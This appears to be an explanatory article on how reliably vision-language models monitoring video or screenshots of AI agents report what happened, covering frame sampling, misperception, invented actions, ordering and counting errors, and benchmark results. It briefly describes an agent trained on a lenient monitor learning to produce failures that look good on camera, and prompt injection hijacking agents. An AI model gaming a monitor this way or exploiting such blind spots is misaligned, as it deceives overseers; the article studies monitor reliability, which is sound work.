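# Can an AI monitor watching video footage of agents be trusted to report what it saw?

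## What does an AI video monitor do, and how can its report be wrong?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. It serves as a video monitor when someone gives it footage of an AI agent at work and asks what the agent did or whether it succeeded. Agents carry out tasks over many steps with little human help, and they now produce far more footage than people can review. Labelling 1,019 agent runs for *OSReward*, a test of VLMs as judges, took people roughly 800 hours (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and training one agent can require millions of such judgments. People therefore use a model to make them, and they need to know how often its reports are true.

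Most of the research concerns two kinds of footage. One is the screen of a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Suppose a user asks the agent to write a note and save it. The last screenshot shows the correctly typed note in an open window. The monitor gets the request and the screenshots and must judge whether the agent completed the task. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show the difficulty. The screen is good evidence of what the agent typed, but someone has to check the file to know whether the text was saved.

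The other kind is camera footage of a robot. For example, someone tells a robot arm to put an apple in a bowl, a camera films the attempt, and the monitor judges from the clip whether the apple ended up in the bowl. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources and asked thirteen models whether the attempts succeeded.

The "footage" a monitor sees may be only a few still images. Researchers call the record of a run a trajectory. It contains screenshots or video, and sometimes the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *OSReward*, the judges saw the last five screenshots along with the agent's actions and reasoning. In *CUAAudit* (2026), the judges worked from the final state of the screen. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their model video and none of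 the agent's text, but they built the video from one screenshot per step. Two of the robot sources in *FailBench* provide only a start frame and an end frame.

### From footage to text

In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the weights, data and code of their video model, so others can inspect how it gets from footage to an answer. The first step is frame sampling, the choice of a limited number of still images to show the model. Molmo2 takes two frames per second, up to a normal limit of 128. If a video is longer than 64 seconds, the software spreads 128 frames evenly over the whole recording, or about one frame every 4.7 seconds for a ten-minute video. It always keeps the last frame.

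A vision encoder then cuts each frame into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector pools neighbouring patches and converts the result into tokens, the units a language model takes as input. The language model processes these visual tokens together with the instruction and writes its answer one token at a time. The answer depends both on the frames and on what the model learned in training about how such scenes usually go.

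Sampling frames is hard to avoid because video takes up so many tokens. *Dual-Signal Adaptive KV-Cache Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common design in which patches are 14 by 14 pixels, so a frame of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. One minute of ordinary video at 30 frames per second would then take just over a million tokens, too many even for a million-token context window (the amount a model can take in at once). *HAS* (2026) explains that most video models look at a subset of frames for this reason. Google's developer documentation for the Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second, with 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise.

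Using fewer tokens per frame also has a drawback, because small text becomes harder to read. This matters in screen recordings, where the evidence of whether a task succeeded may be a small text edit, a shift of the cursor's focus or a dialog that appears and vanishes. Song and colleagues instead save tokens by dropping large uniform areas of the screen and any patch that closely resembles the same patch in an earlier reference frame. They use the saved tokens for sharper frames.

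Some Gemini models can also choose what to look at. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model loads a stretch of video, inspects it, and can reload it at a higher frame rate. Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy on standard video tests. The fixed sample remains the default, so a monitor sees one frame per second unless its builder changes the settings.

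### What a monitor may be asked for

People most often ask a monitor for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run succeeded. That question needs to be more exact than it seems, because an agent can work well without meeting the user's goal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall before it can add the item to the cart. The paper's verifier therefore returns a score for how well the agent worked, a separate verdict on whether the user's goal was met, and a diagnosis that locates each failure in the run. *VeriCUA* adds a third possible verdict, abstention, for runs where the evidence is inconclusive.

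A monitor can also describe what happens in a video. One of Google's sample prompts is a request for the key events, with timestamps. Or the monitor can report only when an event happened. Google's *Video understanding* guide for its robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, includes a prompt for the second at which a task is completed, with an empty answer if it never is. A model's accuracy depends heavily on the question. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model found the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. The same model was right 57.4% of the time when it had to place frames in one of five brackets of progress.

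A monitor can also be used to raise an alarm while the agent is still running, but then it can't use later frames to resolve what is unclear in the current one. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 Operator, a computer-use agent, lists a monitor that checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects suspicious activity. The monitor is meant to catch prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants on a web page to take control of the agent.

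### What people do with the reports

In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the monitor's verdict is the reward, a failed run that the monitor calls a success teaches the agent to fail that way again. It may even teach the agent to produce failures that look good on camera. Sun and colleagues point out in *OSReward* that small random errors average out in an agent's score over many runs, but not in training, which uses each verdict on its own.

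A team filtering training data can use a strict monitor, because if it has plenty of runs it loses little by discarding some good ones. *OSReward* kept only the runs on which several strong judges agreed for its own training set, about 85% of those judged. But someone evaluating an agent must score every run, and often has few of them. Robot researchers typically compare control programs on 20 to 30 real trials, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. Wrongly accepting two failures in 25 trials raises the success rate by eight percentage points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

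An agent can also use the monitor's verdict during a task to decide what to do next. Google DeepMind (2026) describes success detection as how a robot chooses between retrying a failed attempt and moving on. If the monitor mistakes a failed grasp for a success, the robot arm moves to its next step with an empty gripper. The opposite error makes the agent repeat a finished step, which is harmless when the task is wiping a table but expensive when it is buying a plane ticket.

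When a monitor is used in oversight to catch harmful behaviour, a miss can mean that nobody steps in. A false alarm, in which the monitor flags a successful or harmless run, takes up a person's attention, and people stop reading alarms that are nearly always wrong. A monitor that is useless as an alarm might still work well as a data filter.

### Four points where a report can go wrong

**No frame shows the event.** A slip or a pop-up that lasts a third of a second will often fall between two samples taken a second apart, and Google warns that its default sampling rate can miss detail in rapid motion. The gaps tend to be longer in footage of screens. Rosset and colleagues describe failures that appear only briefly, in one screenshot deep inside a long run, and a monitor that sees only the last few screenshots would miss them. Some failures leave no visible mark, such as an operation that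 fails without any warning on the screen, and a higher frame rate would not help to catch these.

**The event is in a frame, but the model does not perceive it.** Navasardyan and colleagues note that only a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace may show whether a peg sits fully in its hole. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels holds 196, so the deciding detail can be smaller than a single patch. Gemini 3 Flash got more verdicts right when they cropped the picture to the relevant region without changing the prompt or the number of frames, so at least some of its errors probably came from failing to perceive details that were in the frame.

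**A model can recognize the objects in a video and still misread the scene.** *FailBench* examined the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in its test. In one attempt, three cameras filmed a gripper and some grapes. From one angle the grapes appear to be between the jaws, but the other two views show them still on the table. The model had all three views, yet it wrote that "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws" and answered that the attempt had succeeded. The review covered only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

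**The model perceives the event and reports something else.** This is the hardest error to establish, because it requires evidence of what happens inside the model. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked each of nine open models 1,000 questions about still images, then replaced every image with a black rectangle. They measured whether the blank picture registered, meaning that it made statements such as "the image is completely black" more probable to the model. They also measured whether it changed the probabilities of the answer, and recorded what the model wrote. In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the blank picture registered and shifted the probabilities, but the model still made up an answer. Four in five of those answers contained no hint that anything was missing. In 18.6% of cases the blank picture registered but barely affected the answer, and in 5.6% it did not register.

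Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72% of cases, while the newer Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98%. A black rectangle is a much cruder test than a missed click, and a model that notices a missing picture hasn't shown that it can answer correctly. Still, the result means that a fluent, specific report does not prove that the model used the image.

It can be impossible to tell from the outside which of these things went wrong. In one *FailBench* clip, the robot drops the apple about 63 seconds in, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, including the last one shown to the model. Gemma-4-31B-it reported that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. This is an action hallucination, a report of an action or outcome that the footage does not show. Sampling did not cause the error, because the frames showed an empty bowl. But the model may have failed to make out the bowl,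 mistaken something else for the apple, or detected the empty bowl and still generated the expected ending. The cause matters for repairing the monitor, because a sharper picture might fix the first problem but would not fix the last.

### Scoring a verdict

To score verdicts, researchers compare them with ground truth: labels from people who reviewed the runs, or from a direct check of the computer or robot. Failure recall is the share of truly failed runs that the monitor calls failed. Success recall is the share of truly successful runs that it calls successful. Here is an invented monitor on 100 runs, 20 of which failed:

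| | Verdict "failed" | Verdict "succeeded" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly failed | 12 | 8 (wrongly accepted failures) | 20 |
| Truly succeeded | 4 (false alarms) | 76 | 80 |

Failure recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and success recall is 76/80, or 0.95. The monitor is right on 88 of the 100 runs, but answering "succeeded" every time would be right on 80. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two recalls, corrects for the imbalance between successes and failures. It is 0.775 for the monitor in the table and 0.50 for one that always answers "succeeded", whatever the mix of cases.

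RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the runs were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on failures and its recall on successes, was 0.53. It helps to see both recalls, because the average doesn't show which way a monitor errs, and judges of computer use tend to make the opposite error and accept failed runs (a leniency bias). Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how often a "succeeded" report will be wrong in practice, since that depends on how common failures are as well.

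Most of the evidence on video monitors concerns verdicts on task success and answers to questions about short videos, and much of it comes from models one or two generations older than the best models available in December 2026. Researchers have tested open-ended reports far less. Clark and colleagues list dense video captioning, the detailed description of what happens in a video, as a less-explored capability, and *FailBench* does not test whether a model can name the failure that occurred. Scores have dropped when researchers asked for more than a yes or no. In *OSReward*, the best judges gave the right verdict on about 90% of runs. The judges were also asked how closely a successful agent's actions had matched the request, which human labelers had rated at one of two levels. The best judge on this question, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two levels.

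## Can it tell what happened when?

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to save a backup of a spreadsheet and then delete last year's rows from the original. If the agent deletes the rows before saving the backup, both files lack them. Either order can end on the same screen, with the shortened spreadsheet open and a new backup file in the folder. A monitor that reports "saved, then deleted" when the agent did the reverse has identified both actions correctly but missed the data loss.

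Timing errors, like other errors, happen either because the frames don't contain the evidence or because the model fails to use it. A single accuracy figure usually doesn't separate the two causes, so experiments that keep the event the same and change the frames are more informative.

### The odds that a frame catches the event

Suppose frames are D seconds apart, and an event lasts d seconds, with d shorter than D. If the event's timing is unrelated to the sampling, the chance that a frame shows it is d/D. This is because the event is equally likely to start at any point between two frames, and the next frame shows it only if it starts in the last d seconds of that interval. An event that lasts at least D seconds always appears in at least one frame.

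If a robot arm drops a cup during a ten-minute video and the fall takes 0.4 seconds, a sample of 32 evenly spaced frames will probably miss it. The frames are 18.75 seconds apart, so the chance that one captures the fall is 0.4/18.75, or about 2%. At one frame per second, the chance is 40%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a frame lands in a three-second gap between two events, where it can help show which came first.

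| Frames from a ten-minute video | Interval | Chance of a frame during a 0.4-second drop | Chance of a frame in a 3-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 in total | 18.75 s | 2% | 16% |
| 128 in total | 4.7 s | 9% | 64% |
| 1 per second | 1 s | 40% | 100% |
| 2 per second | 0.5 s | 80% | 100% |
| 5 per second | 0.2 s | 100% | 100% |

One frame of the drop may not be enough to show direction, because a still image of a cup in mid-air looks much the same whether the cup is falling or rising. The monitor needs at least two informative frames to tell which. Two frames can land inside the 0.4-second fall only if they are less than 0.4 seconds apart, which rules out one or two frames per second. At four frames per second, two frames land inside the fall 60% of the time, and at five they always do.

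The monitor can often infer an event that no frame captured, because the event leaves a trace. If a cup is in the robot's gripper in one frame and on the floor in the next, it went down in between, although the frames may not show whether the robot dropped it or set it down. Some events leave no trace, such as an error message that appears and vanishes or a second click on a button that looks the same afterwards. The monitor will miss these events if no frame captures them.

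Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *The Low-Frequency Trap* that a model counted events in video much more reliably when the events left a lasting change. They generated 2,190 simple 24-second videos with up to twelve events each, and asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to count the events from one frame per second. In some videos, a display changed and stayed that way until the next change. The model counted up to twelve of these changes reliably (at least 80% of totals correct), as long as they came no faster than once a second. In other videos, something blinked. The model didn't reach 80% with blinks at any speed, even when there was only one.

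The kinds of video also look different, so the lasting trace may not explain the whole gap. Some of the failures had little to do with the model. When a video had five or more events at 2.5 per second or faster, sampling one frame per second gave the model far fewer frames than events. It gave the right total in 0.2% of those videos, and its reported times matched only 18.1% of the events.

### Order needs a frame in between

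In the spreadsheet example, saving the backup and deleting the rows both leave lasting traces, so one frame from before and one from after will show that both happened, but not which happened first. To tell the order, the monitor needs a frame from between the two changes. If the gap between them lasts g seconds and is shorter than the interval D between frames, the chance of getting such a frame is g/D, by the same argument as before. With 32 frames from a ten-minute recording and three seconds between the save and the deletion, the chance is 16%.

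Recordings with one screenshot per step avoid this problem because there is always a screenshot between two steps, but the monitor has to receive all of them. A judge that gets only the last five screenshots, as in *OSReward*, can't use them to work out the order of two earlier steps.

Ideally a monitor would recognize such a gap and say that the order is unclear. In November 2026, Feng, Li and colleagues tested this in *EvOrderBench* on 579 episodes from videos of people handling objects. In one episode, someone turns on a lamp and opens a notebook, and the question is which came first. For each episode, they chose four frames that include the deciding moments and four that skip them and show mostly the start and end. They then extended the second set to six frames by adding either the deciding frames or two more views of the start and end. Each comparison uses the same episode, question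 and number of frames, so a model can't use the number of frames as a hint.

The researchers told the models to answer "unclear" unless the images established the order. They asked each episode's four questions twice, with the answer letters swapped the second time. The last column of the table counts an episode only if all eight answers are right.

| Model | Correct order when the frames settle it | "Unclear" when they don't | All eight answers right |
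|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 32.9% | 23.1% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% | 19.3% |

The first three are closed models from the second half of 2026, and they do well on both halves of the task. The others are open models, whose weights anyone can download. Several of them order events almost as well as the closed models when there is evidence for the order, but they also name an order when there isn't. A test that offered only "A first" or "B first" as answers would rank MiniCPM-V4.7 above Gemini 3.8 Flash.

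The unsupported answers are often right, which makes them harder to spot in a monitor's log, where guesses and observations look the same. Feng and colleagues compared these answers with the order shown in the deciding frames, counting only cases in which a model chose the same action under both letter assignments. Depending on the model and on what was missing, 58% to 84% matched the true order. The models pick up on hints in the frames that don't settle the order, such as one object lying on top of another.

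Open models made the most mistakes when the frames showed only one of the two actions. They were better at answering "unclear" when neither was visible. With one visible, most models named an order, and they tended to put the visible action first. That action came first in 52.6% of cases, but the models put it first in up to 88% of the answers they gave. A monitor with this bias that sees a frame of the deletion but none of the save will tend to report "deleted, then saved", even if the agent saved first.

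A model can even recognize that one of two actions is missing from the footage and still say which came first. The researchers asked separately whether the frames established each action. When Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered that they established only one, it still put the two in order in 98% of cases. Its reasoning version, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, did so in 42%. For Qwen3.8-27B, turning reasoning on cut the figure from 69% to 13%.

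These scores probably overstate how well an ordinary monitor would do, because its prompt seldom offers "unclear" as an answer or explains when to use it. A stricter prompt doesn't easily fix this for a weak model. The most explicit wording the researchers tried raised Gemma 4 12B's score on the unanswerable questions to 94.5% but lowered its score on the answerable ones to 18.8%. The researchers picked the frames by hand, so the test doesn't show how often regular sampling leaves the order of events unclear, though the g/D rule gives a rough estimate.

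### When the evidence is in the frames

General video tests are a poor measure of how well a model uses timing information. *Video-Index* (2026) reports that on 51 such tests, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after the researchers shuffled the frames. A model can pass these tests largely by recognizing objects and scenes.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that shortcut by using pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair show the same objects and background and differ only in how things unfold. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each flips between the videos. A model gets credit only if all four answers are right, so guessing earns 6.25%. A model that ignores timing and gives the same answer for both videos earns nothing, although half of its answers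 are correct.

People scored 98.2% on the 600 sets of questions. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of more than 20 models, scored 48.2%, and GPT-5 scored 46.3%. When each answer was scored separately, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.2% of the time and GPT-5 was right 77.3% of the time.

The scores varied with the type of question:

| Type of question | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened (opening or closing, placing or pushing) | 49.5% | 58.3% |
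| How it happened (speed, direction, force, number of repetitions) | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| How events relate (order, overlap, cause, comparison) | 58.3% | 48.4% |

A monitor could report that a robot opened a drawer when it actually closed it. Errors about how an action was done are less obvious but can matter as much. For example, a report may correctly include a glass and a table but omit whether the robot set the glass down or slammed it.

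The models received one frame per second, which is eight or nine frames for a video of average length (8.5 seconds). Some of the missing evidence may have fallen between frames, so Li and colleagues repeated the test at higher frame rates. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2% and GPT-5 to 51.0%. Sparse sampling therefore explains some of the errors, about eight points for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro still trailed people by 42 points, and at ten frames per second it fell back to 49.7%. Most of its gap with people on these short clips looks like a failure to use evidence it had.

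Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TempCloze*, took written answer options out of the task as well. They cut the middle from each of 1,521 videos and gave the models the beginning, the end and four candidate clips. The models had to pick the clip that belongs in the gap. All four candidates come from the same video, so the scene and the objects don't give the answer away. The researchers ran the test in three versions, with different kinds of wrong clips:

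- The wrong clips show other events from the same video. Seed1.8, the strongest model, got 95.1% right and GPT-5.4 got 68.1%.
- The wrong clips start too early, start too late, or include extra footage on both sides. Seed1.8 got 76.9% and GPT-5.4 got 37.4%.
- The wrong clips show the right stretch played backwards, out of order, or with a part repeated. Seed1.8 got 93.8% and GPT-5.4 got 65.2%.

On 100 of the videos, people scored between 96% and 98% on all three versions, where guessing would score 25%. The models were weakest at judging exactly when the missing stretch begins and ends. This version is a severe test of timing because one of the wrong clips contains the whole correct stretch plus extra footage. Seed1.8, when run without reasoning, chose that clip in 75% of its errors on this version. Many monitoring tasks don't need boundaries that exact, but some do. For example, if an agent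 must wait for the user's approval before it pays, a monitor that places the payment a few seconds too late can report an unauthorized purchase as authorized.

Errors on the reversed clips are more worrying for most monitoring. In the third version, 67% of GPT-5.4's wrong picks were the reversed clip. A clip of a robot taking an apple out of a bowl, played backwards, looks a lot like the robot putting it in. A model that mistakes reversed footage for the original could report that the robot put the apple in when it took it out, or confuse selecting a checkbox on a screen with clearing it.

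The choices were also unstable. Pei and colleagues changed the order of the candidate clips on the 150 items that models most often got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a different clip at least once in 55.4% of cases, though its average accuracy moved by less than four points. A monitor whose average accuracy is steady over many runs could therefore still change its verdict on any one of them after a trivial change to the prompt.

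### Counting is harder than noticing

A monitor may notice an event but miscount how often it happened. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,323 questions about whether something happened to a particular object in a real video, how often, and in what order. The videos last 29 seconds on average, and most models received 32 frames, or roughly one every 0.9 seconds. People scored 89.3% overall, while the best of the 23 models, GPT-5.5, scored 47.1%.

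| Type of question | People | GPT-5.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | 94.5% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| How many times did it happen? | 84.0% | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| Put the events in order | 80.0% | 24.8% | 10.4% |

GPT-5.5 got 18.3% of the counting questions right, which is worse than guessing. This is probably due in part to how Chen and colleagues filtered the questions. They used another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to remove questions it could answer without the video, from a single frame, or from shuffled frames. This removes many questions whose answer is the obvious guess, so a model that makes obvious guesses will score below chance on the rest. The 18.3% therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 counts correctly in ordinary footage. The filtered questions were still answerable, since people got 84% of the counts right.

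Suppose an agent clicks "Place order", the page responds slowly, and the agent clicks again, so the user buys everything twice. If the monitor is asked "did the agent place the order?", "yes" is correct but doesn't reveal the duplicate purchase. The monitor can miss the second click because it counts poorly, or because the click may not change the screen and the monitor samples too few frames to catch it.

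### How a scoring rule can halve a number

*Video-MME-v2* (Video-MME Team, 2026) is a broader test with longer videos. People score 90.7 on it and Gemini 3 Pro scores 49.4, though part of that gap comes from how the test is scored. It has 800 videos of about ten minutes each, with four linked questions per video and eight answer options per question. In the project page's counting example, the four questions cover the number of players in one frame, the number of kinds of action in a short clip, the number of times one action occurs across clips, and the number of segments in the whole video.

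For groups like this one, the score is (N/4)², where N is the number of correct answers. One correct answer out of four earns 0.06 instead of 0.25, and three earn 0.56 instead of 0.75. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning, and in those, only correct answers before the first mistake count. A model that gets the first, second and fourth questions right gets credit for only the first two.

By plain accuracy, people scored 94.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1%. The *Video-MME-v2* paper treats the drop from 66.1 to the grouped score of 49.4 as a sign that the model answers related questions inconsistently, but squaring lowers the score of any imperfect model. If a model had a 0.661 chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its average under the squared rule would be 0.661² + (0.661 × 0.339)/4, or about 0.49. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.8 on the groups that use this rule. Assuming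 its accuracy on those groups was close to its overall accuracy, its answers were about as consistent as independent answers would be. The grouped score is a fair measure of how often someone can rely on a whole set of answers, but it is weaker evidence of a separate problem with consistency.

The results without sound are more relevant to a video monitor, since screen recordings often have none. Gemini 3 Pro's grouped score fell from 49.4 to 38.2 when it had only the frames. With frames alone, it scored 45.4 on timing questions, which cover actions, order and change. That was slightly above its 43.2 on basic recognition and well above its 30.2 on complex reasoning. People scored 91.1 on the same timing questions, but they could hear the sound, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

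### Do more frames help?

More frames can help when the original sample was very sparse, but only if the model can handle them. On the timing questions in *Video-MME-v2*, without subtitles, the grouped score of Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning rose from 23.1 to 36.5 when it was given 512 frames instead of 64. For a ten-minute video, that means one frame every 1.2 seconds instead of one almost every ten. The smaller Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 16.0 to 14.0 with the same increase.

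Once the sample is fairly dense, adding more frames helps less or makes results worse. Besides the fall at ten frames per second, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 49.2% with eight frames per video, 50.8% with sixteen and 48.3% with 32. In *TempCloze*, all four models examined got worse at placing the missing stretch in time when they were given 20 frames per clip instead of 8. Pei and colleagues suggest that many near-identical frames draw attention away from the few that matter. That fits the results, but they didn't look inside the models to check.

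The counting experiment in *The Low-Frequency Trap* gives another reason for caution about improved scores. In one type of video, a ball bounces off the walls, and the model has to report the number of bounces and the time of each. When Baskar and colleagues raised the sampling rate from one frame per second to four, Gemini 3.6 Flash's share of correct totals rose from 19.6% to 29.3%. But its score for the reported times, where 100 is a perfect match with the real bounces, fell from 36.6 to 3.7. At four frames per second, nearly every correct total came with a list of times that didn't support it.

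The researchers also gave the model hand-placed frames centred on the bounces. Its totals were then 68.6% correct, though the number of frames may have revealed the answer. The times were still mostly wrong, with a score of 9.7. The model may have seen more of the bounces but lost track of which second each frame belonged to. Whatever the cause, an improvement in a monitor's totals doesn't show that its timestamps are usable as evidence.

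### Does longer reasoning help?

The gains from reasoning range from large to none, and were largest in *EvOrderBench*, where a model has to check whether the frames support an answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B got all eight answers right for 67.5% of episodes, up from 33.0%. It got better at ordering events when the frames showed the order, and at answering "unclear" when they didn't. Reasoning also led models into a mistake on clips that begin after the first action, where the action's result is already visible in the first frame. The question covers only what happens within the clip, so the right answer is "unclear". Reasoning models often treated the visible result as proof that the action came first, and answered "unclear" on only 11% to 57% of these questions.

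On a random 30% of *TimeBlind*, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 50.0% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 25.6% to 36.1%. In *TempCloze*, it raised Seed1.8's accuracy at placing the missing stretch of video in time from 61.9% to 76.9%, a bigger gain than any in the frame-rate experiments above. But in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Gemini 3.6 Flash counted bounces correctly 19.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 20.4% when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it listed more than twice as many bounces as there were.

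On *Video-MME-v2*, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without, but lowered the score of the small model KimiVL-16B by 3.3 points either way. One explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that extra reasoning can't recover details that the model's representation of the video has already lost. If the model never registered a bounce, for example, reasoning won't reveal it, though it can still stop the model from claiming an order that the frames don't support.

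### What newer models have changed

The gap has narrowed most for ordering two clear events. GPT-6.1 Sol made few mistakes on *EvOrderBench* in either direction. In the spreadsheet example, if the frames show the save before the deletion, a model like this will very probably report that order. If they don't, it will usually report that instead, when the prompt allows it. *EvOrderBench* uses only four to six frames per question, so these results may not hold for a recording with hundreds of screenshots.

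Newer models also do better on brief actions. *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) contains 1,000 four-choice questions about fights, sports, dance and other fast movement. The decisive moment typically lasts 0.9 seconds, so a model that sees one frame per second gets at most one frame of it, and one time in ten gets none. Gemini 4 Argon still answered 80.8% correctly, against 65.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, presumably by inferring much of what it missed from the surrounding frames. When the models could go back and request more frames, Gemini 4 Argon rose to 88.1% and Gemini 3.6 Flash to 79.8%. Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions, which may have favoured it.

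Models have also improved on the older tests, but the evidence is more limited. *TimeBlind* predates the Gemini 4 and GPT-6 models. *ORDO* (2026) describes a training method that makes the right answer depend on the order of the frames. It raised the small open model Qwen3.5-9B from 25.0% to about 43% on *TimeBlind*, within about five points of Gemini 3 Pro's score in the original test. This suggests that the weakness came partly from training data that seldom required attention to order. *WeMM-Video* (2026) lists a model that scored 55.6 on *Video-MME-v2*, six points above Gemini 3 Pro but still far below the human score of 90.7.

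Counting has improved least. It was the hardest of the six question types in *VideoACE* when models got a single pass at one frame per second. All five models scored between 36.9% and 45.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 42.9% to 76.2% when it could look at the video again, so many of its errors came from the frames it had started with. Qwen3.7-Flash gained only 3.6 points from the same option, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often stopped after the first round instead of looking again.

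## Does it report actions that never happened?

Besides getting the order or count of real actions wrong, a monitor can report an action that appears nowhere in the footage, as Gemma-4-31B-it did when it reported that the dropped apple was put in the bowl. These inventions tend to be plausible because a video model learns from its training data which actions go with which objects, places and earlier steps. If the frames show a hand moving toward a refrigerator, "opens the refrigerator" is a likely next phrase whether or not the door moves.

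*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys errors in which models report actions or events that never happened. A model that sees a person and a dog can report that the person is dancing with the dog. It may also report that someone is cooking because they are in a kitchen, or report lightning because it hears thunder. The survey cites *FactVC*, a 2023 study of video captions in which mistakes about actions made up 38.3% of the errors.

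Early test results differed widely on how serious the problem was. According to the survey, the best model scored 37.8% on *VideoHallucer* (2024), which pairs a basic question with one about something false, while GPT-4o scored 91.9% on *EventHallusion* (2024), which uses rare events and misleading questions.

### Picking false actions that sound right

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, built a test around the reasons a model might invent a human action. It has 11,306 short clips and 40,493 questions, and it covers three kinds of error:

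- Co-occurrence: the false action often goes with an object, a scene or another action in the clip.
- Inferred sequence: the clip shows the start of something with a predictable ending, but the researchers have cut the ending.
- Similar motion: the false action resembles the real one in purpose, like CPR and the Heimlich maneuver, or the clip looks almost the same as another clip that does contain the action.

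To find tempting false actions for objects, the researchers counted what people do with each object in Charades, a collection of home videos. A simple count would mostly turn up verbs like "hold" and "take", which go with nearly everything. They therefore also used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a verb v is with an object o to how common it is overall:

PMI(o, v) = log [ P(v | o) / P(v) ]

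For example, 306 of the 543 refrigerator actions in their counts are openings, so P(open | refrigerator) is 0.56. Opening makes up about 6% of actions across all objects, so it is about 9.3 times as common with refrigerators as in general. The natural logarithm of 9.3 gives a PMI of 2.23. If opening were as common with refrigerators as it is across all objects, the PMI would be zero.

A false action qualifies if it is common with the object and has positive pointwise mutual information (PMI) with it, but doesn't happen in the clip. The real action comes from the less common half of what people do with that object. A model that relies on what people usually do with an object, rather than on the clip, will therefore tend to miss the real action and confirm the false one.

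The researchers tested ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading closed models. Each model got 32 frames per clip, or almost four per second for the average 8.3-second clip, so sparse sampling can't explain many of the errors. To offset any habit of saying yes, they asked each question in two opposite wordings, once asking whether the video shows the action and once whether it shows "no one" doing it.

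The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over both wordings. Guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the best score among all ten models on a stricter measure, which counts a matched pair of questions only if both answers are right. Guessing would score 25% on this measure.

| What suggests the false action | Qwen3-VL-8B, action present | Qwen3-VL-8B, action absent | Best paired score of ten models |
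|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 74.5% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| The scene | 88.6% | 61.3% | 63.1% |
| A neighbouring action | 81.2% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| An expected ending | 95.7% | 14.5% | 29.1% |
| An action with a similar purpose | 88.0% | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| A clip that looks similar | 91.5% | 42.6% | 36.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B is good at confirming actions that happened, but in four of the six rows it does worse than guessing when the action is absent. Testing it only on actions that happened would make it look fairly reliable.

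### The missing splash

The researchers took clips from eleven sports events and stopped each one before the athlete landed, entered the water or released the object. When they asked directly whether the clip showed the expected ending, Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes for 96% of the clips that lacked it.

They then cut dives off at different points before the splash and asked about the water entry. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 80.4% when the clip stopped a tenth of the way through, 27.6% at three tenths, 5.9% at the halfway point and 0.5% at seven tenths, when the diver was still in the air. The model got worse as it saw more of the dive, as one would expect if it were inferring the ending from the earlier steps.

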